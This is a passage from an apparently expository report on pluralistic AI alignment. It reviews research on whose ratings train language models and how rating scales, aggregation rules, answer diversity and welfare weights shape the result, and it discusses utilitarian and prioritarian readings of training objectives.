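*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) simulated juries of 30 drawn from invented populations with 16th-, 20th- and 21st-century values. The juries voted on answers to three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, under four voting rules. When all the jurors came from one century, the same answer usually won under all four rules in seven of nine cases. When juries were drawn evenly from all three centuries, this happened on only one question. On gender equality, for instance, the 16th-century favourite won under two rules and the 20th-century favourite under the other two. The 21st-century jurors held a third of the seats, but their favourite was never the most frequent winner. Freedman set the populations' values by hand, so the simulation illustrates how jury membership and voting rule can interact but is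 not evidence about real raters.

### Training on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained models on different groups' ratings. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers that a model without safety filters gave to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. On average, three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85 per cent of cases.

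Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages are probably changes in odds, not points on the scale, because the analysis was an ordinal regression. The researchers then tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each group.

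| Ratings used for training | Quality measured | Average difference between the tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

The choice of raters therefore measurably changed the finished models, but it is less clear whether it made them better for anyone. GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs and agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, but it applied one standard to every output, while the experiment started from the premise that groups apply different standards. Black participants had found the original answers more emotionally aware, so their ratings indicated less need to change them. A lower score from GPT-4o-mini does not mean that Black users would like the result less. To find that out, the researchers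 would have had to ask each group to rate the tuned models.

Members of the same group also often disagreed. Agreement on toxicity within the six groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Recruiting some members of a group therefore does not ensure that every member's views are represented.

### Rating scales and majority votes

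Ali and colleagues also varied how they recorded the ratings and dealt with disagreement, this time using everyone's toxicity ratings. Suppose three people rate an answer's toxicity as 2, 2 and 5. A majority vote records 2, which gives the third person's rating no weight. The average is 3, which reflects the third person's view and how strongly they hold it. A trainer who keeps only unanimous ratings discards the answer, so none of the three ratings affects training.

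| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity from the untuned model |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First person's rating only | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

In this experiment, keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than did majority voting, which many engineers would regard as data cleaning. The difference, 0.084, is more than twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

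Part of the advantage may come from having more data. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 training examples for 1,761 answers, while unanimous ratings cover only about 260 answers. But averaging leaves one rating per answer, as a majority vote does, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating. This suggests that the strength of minority views carries useful information. The results don't show that the minority preferred the resulting model, since the test measured only toxicity.

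A coarser scale also discards information. Reducing the five points to three lowered the improvement in toxicity to 0.225, and reducing them to "agree" and "disagree" lowered it to 0.198. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so people without a firm view on an answer had no influence on how the model learned from it.

### The range of answers on offer

A rater can be in the pool, with full weight, and still be unable to express what they want. Suppose a user tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some raters would prefer a reply that draws on religious faith, and others a secular one. If all the replies on offer are secular, the raters who wanted a religious one can vote only on tone or length, and the model can't learn the preference that matters most to them.

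This example comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which tested how common the problem is by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among replies to 20 everyday requests. The researchers selected replies that varied along two dimensions on which people differ in international surveys of values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to an emphasis on individual autonomy ("self-expression").

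Within every country, people's preferences differed widely. But when 21 leading models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their replies leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and the replies matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. Engineers usually get candidate answers by sampling a model several times, with some randomness in the choice of words. On average, a set of four such answers included a traditional one 15 per cent of the time and a survival-oriented one 30 per cent. More randomness didn't reliably help, because it changes the wording more than the values.

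Zhang and colleagues got much more varied responses from one model by asking it to write four together "that represent diverse values", without naming any values. The chance of at least one traditional answer rose to 60 per cent, and of at least one survival-oriented answer to 53 per cent. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

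To test the effect on training, they took the prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o play a rater who always preferred one of the four kinds of values. Fine-tuning on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, barely taught the new model to share that preference. With answers that a single model had written together, the tuned models expressed the chosen values more clearly than the untuned ones in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. PRISM had recruited an unusually diverse set of people, but the answers they were shown limited what a model could learn from their ratings.

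The researchers then used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The dataset records who made each comparison, unlike HH, an earlier public dataset of 169,352 comparisons by only 115 people. For 2,582 of the prompts in Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, which lets researchers separate disagreement about an answer from differences in what people ask.

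The remedy is incomplete. Nearly half of the sets still lacked a survival-oriented answer, and the researchers measured diversity along two dimensions they had picked in advance. A preference that the model does not associate with "diverse values" could still be missing from the sets.

### Welfare-aware acquisition

Human labels cost money, so trainers increasingly let a language model guess what a person would prefer and only sometimes ask the person. The guesses are more accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) choose whom to ask by maximising a social welfare function.

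Each person faces M comparisons. For comparisons that the person has not labelled, the trainer uses the model's guess, a probability between 0 and 1. Person i's utility is

Uᵢ = 1 − (sum of expected squared errors on the unlabelled comparisons) / M

so it is 1 if the person labels everything and lower when the guesses are poor. The trainer has a fixed number of labels to buy and spends them to maximise

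w₁(U₁ + ε)^ρ / ρ + … + wₙ(Uₙ + ε)^ρ / ρ, for ρ ≤ 1 other than 0

with logarithms when ρ is 0. Ding and colleagues set ε, a small constant, at 0.5. This is the alpha family again, with α = 1 − ρ. (The symbol ρ has nothing to do with the earlier mixture of mean and minimum.) At ρ = 1 the curve is a straight line, and lower values favour people whose preferences the guesses represent badly. The w's let a designer favour a chosen group for other reasons, by counting each member γ times as much as anyone else. An educational chatbot might, for instance, favour students who want guiding questions instead of quick answers.

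The value of one more label from person i is then roughly

(expected error that the label removes / M) × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^(ρ−1)

The trainer doesn't know the error in advance, so they estimate it from other language models' predictions. Suppose the first model predicts a 90 per cent chance that Ann prefers a certain answer. If the others also predict 90 per cent, the expected squared error is 0.09. If they predict 30 per cent, the error is 0.57, and a label from Ann is worth over six times as much.

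The purchasing rule is greedy. The trainer buys the label with the highest value, updates the utility of the person who supplied it, and repeats. Ding and colleagues prove that this rule finds the best overall plan, which greedy rules often miss. One person's labels don't affect another's utility, and each label bought from a person either lowers the value of that person's remaining labels or leaves it unchanged. A label that the trainer passes over therefore never becomes more valuable later.

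The guarantee covers only the estimated welfare. If all the language models misjudge someone in the same way, they agree, the estimated error is small, and the rule gives no reason to ask that person. The finding that 21 models lean towards the same values makes this a serious concern for people with traditional values.

The main experiments used fictional people, each defined by a written profile, with synthetic preferences. The "human" labels were the dataset's own answers, which the researchers revealed when the rule selected them. This table gives average utility, in per cent, for the profiles from Africa when the trainer buys labels for 20 per cent of comparisons. The favoured group is a tenth of the profiles, chosen at random.

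| Labels | Everyone | Worst-represented tenth | Favoured group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses only | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Bought at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Welfare-aware, γ = 1, ρ = 1 | **90.4** | **87.5** | 90.4 |
| Welfare-aware, γ = 2, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | **94.4** |

Most of the improvement over buying labels at random comes from finding the wrong guesses, which the version with equal weights and no curve also does. In three of the four regions tested, moving from that version to γ = 2 and ρ = −5 helped the favoured group but slightly hurt the worst-represented tenth, which a ρ of −5 is supposed to protect.

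This follows from the formula. At the start, the worst-represented tenth has an average utility of 0.771, compared with 0.819 for everyone together. With ε at 0.5 and ρ at −5, the curve gives the worse-off people only about 25 per cent more weight, while γ = 2 gives members of the favoured group 100 per cent more. With γ at 1, the same change in ρ raised the worst-represented tenth by 0.08 to 0.29 points. With γ at 2 and a straight line, the favoured tenth received over a third of all the labels. An α of 6 has little effect when people's measured utilities are close together, even though it sounds like a strong priority for the badly off.

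Ding and colleagues also trained language models on the mixed labels. Training on true labels alone gave higher average accuracy at predicting preferences than training on guesses alone. With γ = 2 and ρ = −5, human labels for 20 per cent of comparisons closed 75 to 86 per cent of that gap, compared with 50 to 59 per cent for the best rival method. The gains extended to profiles that had supplied no labels, so people outside the pool can benefit when others resemble them.

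But the welfare settings made little difference to the finished models. Across four combinations of γ and ρ in two regions, average utility varied by at most 0.13 percentage points, whether measured for everyone, the worst-represented tenth or the favoured group. Choosing between welfare-aware and random buying made a difference of at least 0.37 points. Training mostly removed the effect of the stated priority, as it did with the weights on cats and dogs in image classifiers.

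It's also uncertain how far the results apply to real people. The researchers tested the purchasing step on real survey answers from four regions but trained no models on those answers. Thirteen people ranked some of the trained models' replies, and on average they ranked replies from welfare-aware buying about as highly as those from full labelling. However, they were judging what would suit a fictional profile, not what they wanted themselves.

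### When raters contradict themselves

So far, this report has treated a person's label as the truth about what that person wants. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *Position*. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form an opinion on the spot that depends on the wording. Political scientists have documented such answers in surveys since the 1960s.

Some raters judged near-identical material more than once. In PRISM, 20 per cent of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, 36 per cent did. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. One PluriHarms rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

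Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking raters for consistency, for example by repeating a few questions, and excluding or giving less weight to answers that seem to reflect no preference. This is a choice of welfare weights, and in PluriHarms it reduced the influence of people with more permissive views. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters raised the average score and changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests. A chatbot trained on the filtered ratings would probably refuse more often.

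A check of the pool's demographics would not reveal this loss. Age, ideology, personality and other characteristics explained almost none of the differences in consistency. The filtered pool could therefore be as balanced as the original on every characteristic companies normally record and still lean towards one side of the question.

Ghafouri and colleagues take the pattern as evidence that the inconsistency is more than random noise, but part of the pattern could be an effect of the scale. Someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to vary and will look consistent whether or not they thought about the requests, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can vary in both directions. If so, the filter favours strict raters partly because they are strict.

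Inconsistency can also come from a real conflict of values. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave clearly different scores to exactly the same answer from the same model. They classified 25 as having no preference behind them and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. In one of the 14, a rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The rater may have found the reply fair one time and evasive the other, and both reactions are reasonable. Averaging the two scores keeps the rater's mixed view, while excluding the rater leaves the decision to people who saw only one side. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such answers carry some information and recommend excluding only those with none, but deciding which answers have none takes judgment. They also leave open whether filtering improves the trained model.

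### Correcting each person's use of the scale

Two people who like an answer equally may give it 60 and 90, because one rarely moves the slider far and the other often does. Kirk and colleagues noted that their average-rating measure of welfare assumes everyone uses the scale the same way. When they adjusted for each person's habits before averaging, the best and worst of the 21 models roughly kept their ranks, but the ranks in the middle changed.

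Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimates these habits for each rater. The method starts with a reward model trained on everybody's pooled preferences, and assumes that

rater j's score = αⱼ × (reward model's score) + βⱼ + error

The offset βⱼ reflects how generous the rater is, and the slope αⱼ how strongly their ratings respond to the reward model's score. (This α is not the one in alpha-fairness.) A few ratings give only a rough estimate of a person's slope, so Raj blends it with the average slope of all raters:

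blended slope = ω × (rater's own slope) + (1 − ω) × (average slope), with ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is how much true slopes vary between people, and V is the uncertainty in this person's estimate. V falls as they supply more ratings. The same approach applies to the offset.

On PRISM, the correction lowered the typical error in predicting a person's ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.6 per cent. Using each rater's own estimates without blending lowered it by 7.0 per cent. The correction is worthwhile only with about five or more ratings per person, and with three it did worse than treating everyone alike. Demographics could not replace the correction, because only gender, of six characteristics, had a detectable link with raters' offsets, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variation.

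The correction almost never changes which of two answers the system expects a person to prefer, because stretching or shifting a person's scale keeps the answers in the same order. It matters when a trainer combines scores from different people. Suppose Ann rates two answers 90 and 10, and Bob rates them 45 and 55. The averages are 67.5 and 32.5, so Ann's preferred answer wins. If the trainer first stretches both people's ratings to cover the same range, the answers tie. Stretching is fair if Ann just tends to use the ends of the slider, but if she cares eight times as much as Bob, it discards that difference, which a utilitarian needs to know.

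Raj reports that most of the variation in slopes on PRISM reflects differences in values, not noise in the ratings. That counts against removing the variation as a quirk of the slider. People with low slopes don't necessarily care less, because the slope measures how far a person's ratings follow the pooled reward model. Someone with strong but unusual tastes will have a low slope too, because the model rewards things they don't want.

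The blending serves unusual people worst when they supply little data, because it treats them as nearly average. On PRISM, raters supplied between 6 and 144 ratings, and for those with the fewest, V was up to about four times τ². Suppose a rater has six ratings and a V of four times τ², and that their own slope is 3 while the average is 1. Then ω is 0.2 and the blended slope is 1.4. With 144 ratings as informative as those six, ω would be 0.86 and the blended slope 2.7.

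The correction helped 72 per cent of raters and hurt 28 per cent. It helps most raters because the average is a better guess than a handful of noisy ratings. But if under-represented groups also supply fewer ratings per person, the correction will pull them hardest towards the majority's habits. Raj recommends checking minority raters separately wherever a decision depends on rare preferences that really are extreme.

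## Whether choosing an average commits anyone to a moral view

Raj designed the correction for rating scales to predict ratings better, but it also changes how much an enthusiastic rater counts. An engineer could fairly object that nobody takes a position in ethics just by stretching a scale, capping a weight or squaring a loss. Whether the objection succeeds depends on which of three claims it is aimed at:

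1. The designer holds a moral view, such as that everyone's gains matter equally.
2. The objective ranks outcomes for people as some moral view would.
3. The designer is answerable for that ranking, so the people it affects can reasonably ask for an explanation.

One of these can be true without the others. An engineer may sincerely believe that badly served people should get priority, but give them heavy weights that have no effect on the finished model, as happened with the image classifiers. A contractor who isn't a utilitarian may apply a client's formula that ranks outcomes as a utilitarian would.

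Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, point out that a planner who gives everyone a weight of 1 has still chosen weights. They conclude that optimising an unweighted average is "in effect making a statement about how value should be distributed". Their argument supports the claim about ranking. But a statement requires someone who means it, and the use of an unweighted average does not by itself show that anyone means this one.

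### Weights chosen for statistical reasons

The reasons designers give mostly count against the idea that they were acting on a moral view. Google's engineers began counting phones equally to protect privacy, and InstructGPT's designers gave prompts equal weight to prevent overfitting. Another common reason is to limit statistical noise. If every example carries the same amount of independent noise, the per-user average for the three users has about 12 times the variance of the per-example average, because user 3's single example gets a third of the weight.

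*Whose Preferences?*, from the Stanford course Machine Learning from Human Preferences, describes this trade-off for an assistant that learns from past reviews of conference papers. If every review counts equally, senior researchers at top institutions have the most influence, because editors invite them to review more often. Counting every reviewer equally removes that advantage but makes the estimates noisier.

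Lower variance is a neutral reason for choosing an average only if both averages estimate the same thing. If senior and junior reviewers wanted the same kind of help, averaging over reviews would estimate what they want more precisely, and nobody would lose. If they want different help, the average over reviews is a precise estimate of what heavy reviewers mostly want, while the average over reviewers is a noisy estimate of what reviewers in general want. A designer who picks the average over reviews because it is less noisy is then also changing whose wants are estimated.

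The motive for choosing an average also doesn't change its effect on people. A light typist gets the same suggestions whether the engineer capped heavy typists' weights for privacy or for fairness. Motives matter more for blame, since we judge someone who neglects a group out of contempt more harshly than someone who overlooks it while fixing a technical problem.

A person can be answerable for a decision without being at fault. A planner who routes a road past someone's house owes that person reasons, even if the route is the best available. How much a designer has to explain plausibly depends on whether they could foresee the effect, whether they had an alternative, and how much is at stake. Gboard's engineers could calculate each phone's weight in the average and had other formulas to choose from, but most users stand to lose only a few keystrokes. The designer of a cancer detector may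 have the same foresight and choice, but has far more to explain because the stakes are higher.

Designers can also learn of an effect after launch. In one illustration from Machine Learning from Human Preferences, a feedback loop like Hashimoto's increases an advantage from 10 to 40 per cent after 15 rounds. A designer who could not have predicted this could still have measured the gap long before the fifteenth round.

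The course argues that claims of technical neutrality prevent accountability, and it recommends recording what each choice favours, what it sacrifices, who benefits and who is harmed. Its example for volume weighting lists statistical efficiency as the value favoured, equal influence as the value sacrificed, and minimum sampling quotas as a way to reduce the harm. An engineer could fill in this record without accepting any theory of justice.

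To find out whether a designer holds a moral view, we could ask what they would do if the technical reason disappeared. Google's published papers don't show whether it would still count phones equally if it could protect privacy just as well with other weights, at no extra cost. Heidari and colleagues, by contrast, imposed a floor on average utility and defended it by appealing to a veil of ignorance, so they were clearly arguing for a moral position.

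### One choice fits many rules

An observer can learn little about a trainer's values from one choice of model. If the trainer weights users equally, model B has the lowest average whether or not the trainer squares the losses, so an observer can't tell from the choice of B whether the trainer gives extra weight to high losses.

Even if the observer knows that the trainer applies no curve, many weights remain possible. B has the lowest weighted average loss whenever

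a₁ < 2a₂ + 0.5a₃ and a₃ < a₁ + 1.5a₂

where the a's are the three users' weights. About 59 per cent of all the ways to divide the weight satisfy both conditions, including some that give user 3 nothing and one that gives user 2 everything. The observer learns only that user 1 has less than two thirds of the weight, user 3 less than 60 per cent, and user 2 more than about 7 per cent.

Further choices would narrow the range, but even a complete ranking of every possible outcome would not reveal the trainer's reasons for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) distinguishes a ranking from its justification and cites a theorem showing that any prioritarian ranking is also a ranking by total well-being minus some measure of inequality.

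Similarly, the square root of the average squared loss ranks models in the same order as the average squared loss, and it splits into two parts.

| Model | Average loss | Addition for inequality | Root of average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.580 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.055 | **0.455** |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

One trainer may minimise the last column because she thinks high losses matter more, regardless of how other people are doing. Another may do so because he thinks low losses and equality are separate goods. The first trainer's reason is prioritarian, and the philosopher Derek Parfit explained it by comparison with altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

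The two trainers would always choose the same model, but they would disagree about levelling down in a way that no loss function represents. Both would call it worse overall, but the one who values equality would think it better in one respect.

People can also have different reasons for using rules that weight sorted losses. A trainer might use such a rule out of caution about who the future users will be. In *Relative Priority*, Buchak offers a moral reason for weighting people by rank, that the good of the relatively worse-off matters more, even though inequality is not bad in itself.

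### Diminishing benefit or priority to the worse off

A utilitarian can also have a reason to penalise high losses more. Suppose a few bad suggestions hardly bother anyone, while many make a keyboard useless, so that a user with loss L has well-being 1 − L². A utilitarian trainer, who maximises total well-being, will then minimise the sum of squared losses.

A prioritarian trainer might think instead that well-being falls steadily with loss, so that it equals 1 − L, but that gains matter more when they go to worse-off people. If this trainer uses the curve g(u) = 1 − (1 − u)², which rises and flattens out between 0 and 1, each user contributes

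g(1 − L) = 1 − L²

to the total. The two objectives are identical, so no choice between models could reveal which trainer made it. Mixed views are possible too. If well-being is 1 − L^1.5, the milder curve g(u) = 1 − (1 − u)^(4/3) again gives 1 − L².

The trainers would choose different objectives if someone measured how much harm errors do. In the next table, each trainer keeps their own moral view and updates the objective to fit the finding.

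| Finding about well-being | Utilitarian minimises | Utilitarian's choice | Prioritarian minimises | Prioritarian's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It equals 1 − L | Sum of losses | B | Sum of squares | B |
| It equals 1 − L² | Sum of squares | B | Sum of fourth powers | C |

Two people can use the same formula but respond differently to new evidence, and the formula does not show this difference. For example, if better evidence showed that the value of an extra pound falls more slowly as income rises, someone who reads the UK Treasury's exponent of 1.3 as an estimate would lower it, while someone who reads it partly as a moral priority might not.

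The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism and utilitarianism differ at all. A prioritarian adds up g(well-being), but if we called that quantity "well-being", the prioritarian would be a utilitarian. The usual reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a measure of well-being has to be plausible independently of the moral ranking rather than constructed to fit it. This reply works if such a measure exists.

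Prioritarians disagree about which measure of well-being to use. Greaves (2015) argues in *Antiprioritarianism* that those who treat the quantity of well-being as a basic notion hold an entirely different theory from those who define their view using utilities inferred from gambles. A trainer who squares losses and calls it priority for the worse-off still has to say which quantity measures how badly off someone is.

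Calling the curve diminishing benefit doesn't make it easier to defend. In *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, Nebel and Stefansson show that a reasonable-looking dislike of small inequalities can imply an extreme dislike of large ones. Suppose everyone starts equal, and a prioritarian planner would refuse, whatever the starting level, to take 10 units of well-being from half the population to give the other half 11. The slope of the planner's curve must then fall to at most 10/11 of its value over every 21 units. These reductions compound, so the planner must also refuse to take 168 units from half the population, however much the other half would gain.

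Nebel and Stefansson find that the problem also affects utilitarians who object to unequal wealth because money brings diminishing benefits. The problem is less severe for losses that cannot fall below zero, since no user can then gain without limit. But a trainer who picks a curve because it gives sensible results for small differences should still check its results for large ones.

### Is a sum of utilities a sum of well-being?

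One way to find out whether a curve describes benefit or moral priority is to ask which gambles people would accept for their own sake. Harsanyi based the utilities in his theorem on such gambles. Sen objected that the theorem therefore doesn't establish utilitarianism, and Weymark developed the criticism in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2015), Fleurbaey and Mongin separate two points in the criticism.

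Sen argues that utilities inferred from gambles need not be proportional to well-being. Economists call both "utility", which *Lessons from economics* identifies as a source of mistakes.

Weymark argues that the linear form of a sum of utilities has no moral significance, because it results from an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose Ann's utilities for three prizes are 0, 0.5 and 1, and an analyst squares them to get 0, 0.25 and 1. The new numbers describe her preferences just as well, as long as the analyst takes square roots before averaging over a gamble. If the analyst squares everyone's utilities, the rule changes from a sum of utilities to a sum of square roots, but it still ranks every outcome as before.

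Harsanyi replied that Sen was proposing a "camouflage operation", in which people rank policies by the sum of these utilities but refuse to call them welfare. Greaves thinks that Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but defends him on the grounds that "well-being" was as vague as "big". A cubic package that is twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide if "big" refers to the length of a side, but only 26 per cent wider if it refers to volume. Ordinary usage doesn't settle which is meant.

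Sen thought that people could judge differences in well-being by introspection, without considering gambles. Greaves rejects introspection as a sufficient test, since someone can feel sure that a question has an answer even when its words have no definite meaning. But she also rejects the demand that every term come with its own measurement procedure, because even "mass" in physics would fail it.

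Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen with a proof instead. They start from a utilitarian who already has a measure of well-being:

1. This utilitarian ranks outcomes that involve no risk by the sum of people's well-being. For each person, well-being and gamble-based utility put outcomes in the same order, but they may disagree about the size of the differences.
2. Suppose the utilitarian can extend the ranking to gambles while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of gamble-based utilities then gives the same ranking.
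3. Now move one unit of well-being from Ann to Bob. Total well-being stays the same, so Ann's weighted utility must fall by exactly as much as Bob's rises, whatever levels they started from.
4. This is possible only if everyone's utility rises in a straight line with their well-being.
5. Anyone else who meets Harsanyi's conditions also ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of these utilities, and so by a weighted sum of well-being.

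The proof assumes that people's well-being varies continuously and independently enough, but the more contestable assumption is in step 2. Suppose people are cautious with their own well-being and value a gamble by the average square root of what they might get. Ya and Zeke can each have 50 units for certain, or a coin toss can decide which of them gets 81 and which gets 25. Both prefer the certain 50, since its square root is 7.07 and the gamble's average is 7. The utilitarian prefers the gamble because the total is 106 however the coin lands, compared with 100 for the certain option.

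In this case the utilitarian must give up one of Harsanyi's conditions, while a prioritarian who adds up square roots can keep them all. Fleurbaey and Mongin's proof therefore shows that Harsanyi's conditions lead to a weighted sum of well-being if a utilitarian can accept them all. A critic who thinks people may reasonably be cautious with their own well-being will reply that a utilitarian can't accept them all. Fleurbaey and Mongin present the result as an answer to Sen, not as a justification of utilitarianism.

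Broome and Mathias Risse tried another defence, based on measurement theory. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) accepts that they found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but finds their proposal inadequate on normative grounds.

### From sums of utilities to sums of losses

There is less reason to treat a sum of losses as a measure of well-being than Harsanyi's sum of utilities, which at least reflects the gambles people would accept. To apply his theorem to plain losses, a trainer would need to know, for instance, that users are indifferent between a sure loss of 0.5 and an even chance of 0.2 or 0.8. No one asked users about such preferences in the federated and worst-group experiments.

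Weymark's point also applies, because a loss is only one way to assign numbers to how well a model does. Suppose two users each need one prediction, and a trainer compares two models by the probability each model gives to the right word.

| Probabilities for the two users | Average probability | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | **0.5** | 1.20 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.92** |

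Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives the right word, so minimising its average across users maximises the product of those probabilities. This amounts to maximising Nash welfare if each user's well-being equals that probability, or to a utilitarian rule if well-being falls in proportion to cross-entropy. An engineer who takes a plain average of this standard loss may therefore already be applying a logarithmic curve to well-being.

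This makes it harder to say which moral view an objective resembles. But the engineer's ranking of the two models doesn't depend on which view that is, and neither does the effect on the user whose probability is 0.1 or 0.4. So a claim that an objective ranks outcomes the way a moral view does is incomplete unless it specifies how loss relates to well-being.

### Measuring welfare instead of loss

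Rosenfeld and Xu's remedy is to make welfare the objective. Their main example is a school with limited funds for helping students pass an exam. It trains a model to predict who would benefit from the help, and gives all students equal importance in training. The model may still be less accurate for borderline students, and it doesn't take account of how much passing would improve each student's life. They propose treating accurate predictions as a scarce good and maximising the sum over people of

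v × (1 if the prediction is correct, 0 if it is wrong)

where v is how much a correct prediction is worth to that person. They then extend the idea to the decisions that follow from predictions, and to companies whose own goals conflict with users' welfare.

Suppose there are 100 richer and 100 poorer students, and a correct prediction is worth 1 to each richer student and 2 to each poorer one.

| Model | Correct for richer students | Correct for poorer students | Total correct | Total value |
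|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 60 | **150** | 210 |
| Y | 70 | 75 | 145 | **220** |

A school that maximises accuracy chooses X, and one that maximises welfare chooses Y. But the school has to learn the values, and if it asks families and the richer ones also claim a value of 2, X scores higher, 300 to 290. Rosenfeld and Xu anticipate this problem, noting that people know their own values better than the system does and have a reason to exaggerate them.

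Observing behaviour avoids relying on what people claim, but it can also mislead. In an example from Machine Learning from Human Preferences, a senior professor with a light teaching load writes 800-word reviews, while a postdoc who works 60-hour weeks writes 400 words at midnight. A system that takes length as a sign of care will learn mostly from the professor, but the postdoc writes less for lack of time and may care just as much.

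Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge that even estimating welfare is "far from trivial". Welfare depends on what happens after the system makes its decisions, so an evaluator must either control those decisions or estimate what would have happened under different ones. With a few exceptions, studies combine real data with simulated behaviour. Rosenfeld and Xu also list the need to compare people's utilities among the standard criticisms of welfare economics. They mention Sen's capabilities approach, which focuses on whether people can achieve what they seek, as an alternative.

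These difficulties weaken the claim that an objective ranks outcomes as a moral view would, especially where the loss has little connection to anything people care about. But maximising plain accuracy isn't neutral either. If the school does so because it can't measure v, it is still guessing, because it treats a correct prediction as worth the same to everyone. That guess may do less damage than a bad estimate of v, since families can't manipulate it and people are unlikely to mistake it for a measurement.

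The school may not need to know exactly how much more a correct prediction is worth to a poorer student than to a richer one. Y is better if it is worth at least a third more, and X is better otherwise. The school could publish this threshold with the accuracy figures for each group, and parents could dispute the school's choice without first agreeing on how to measure well-being.
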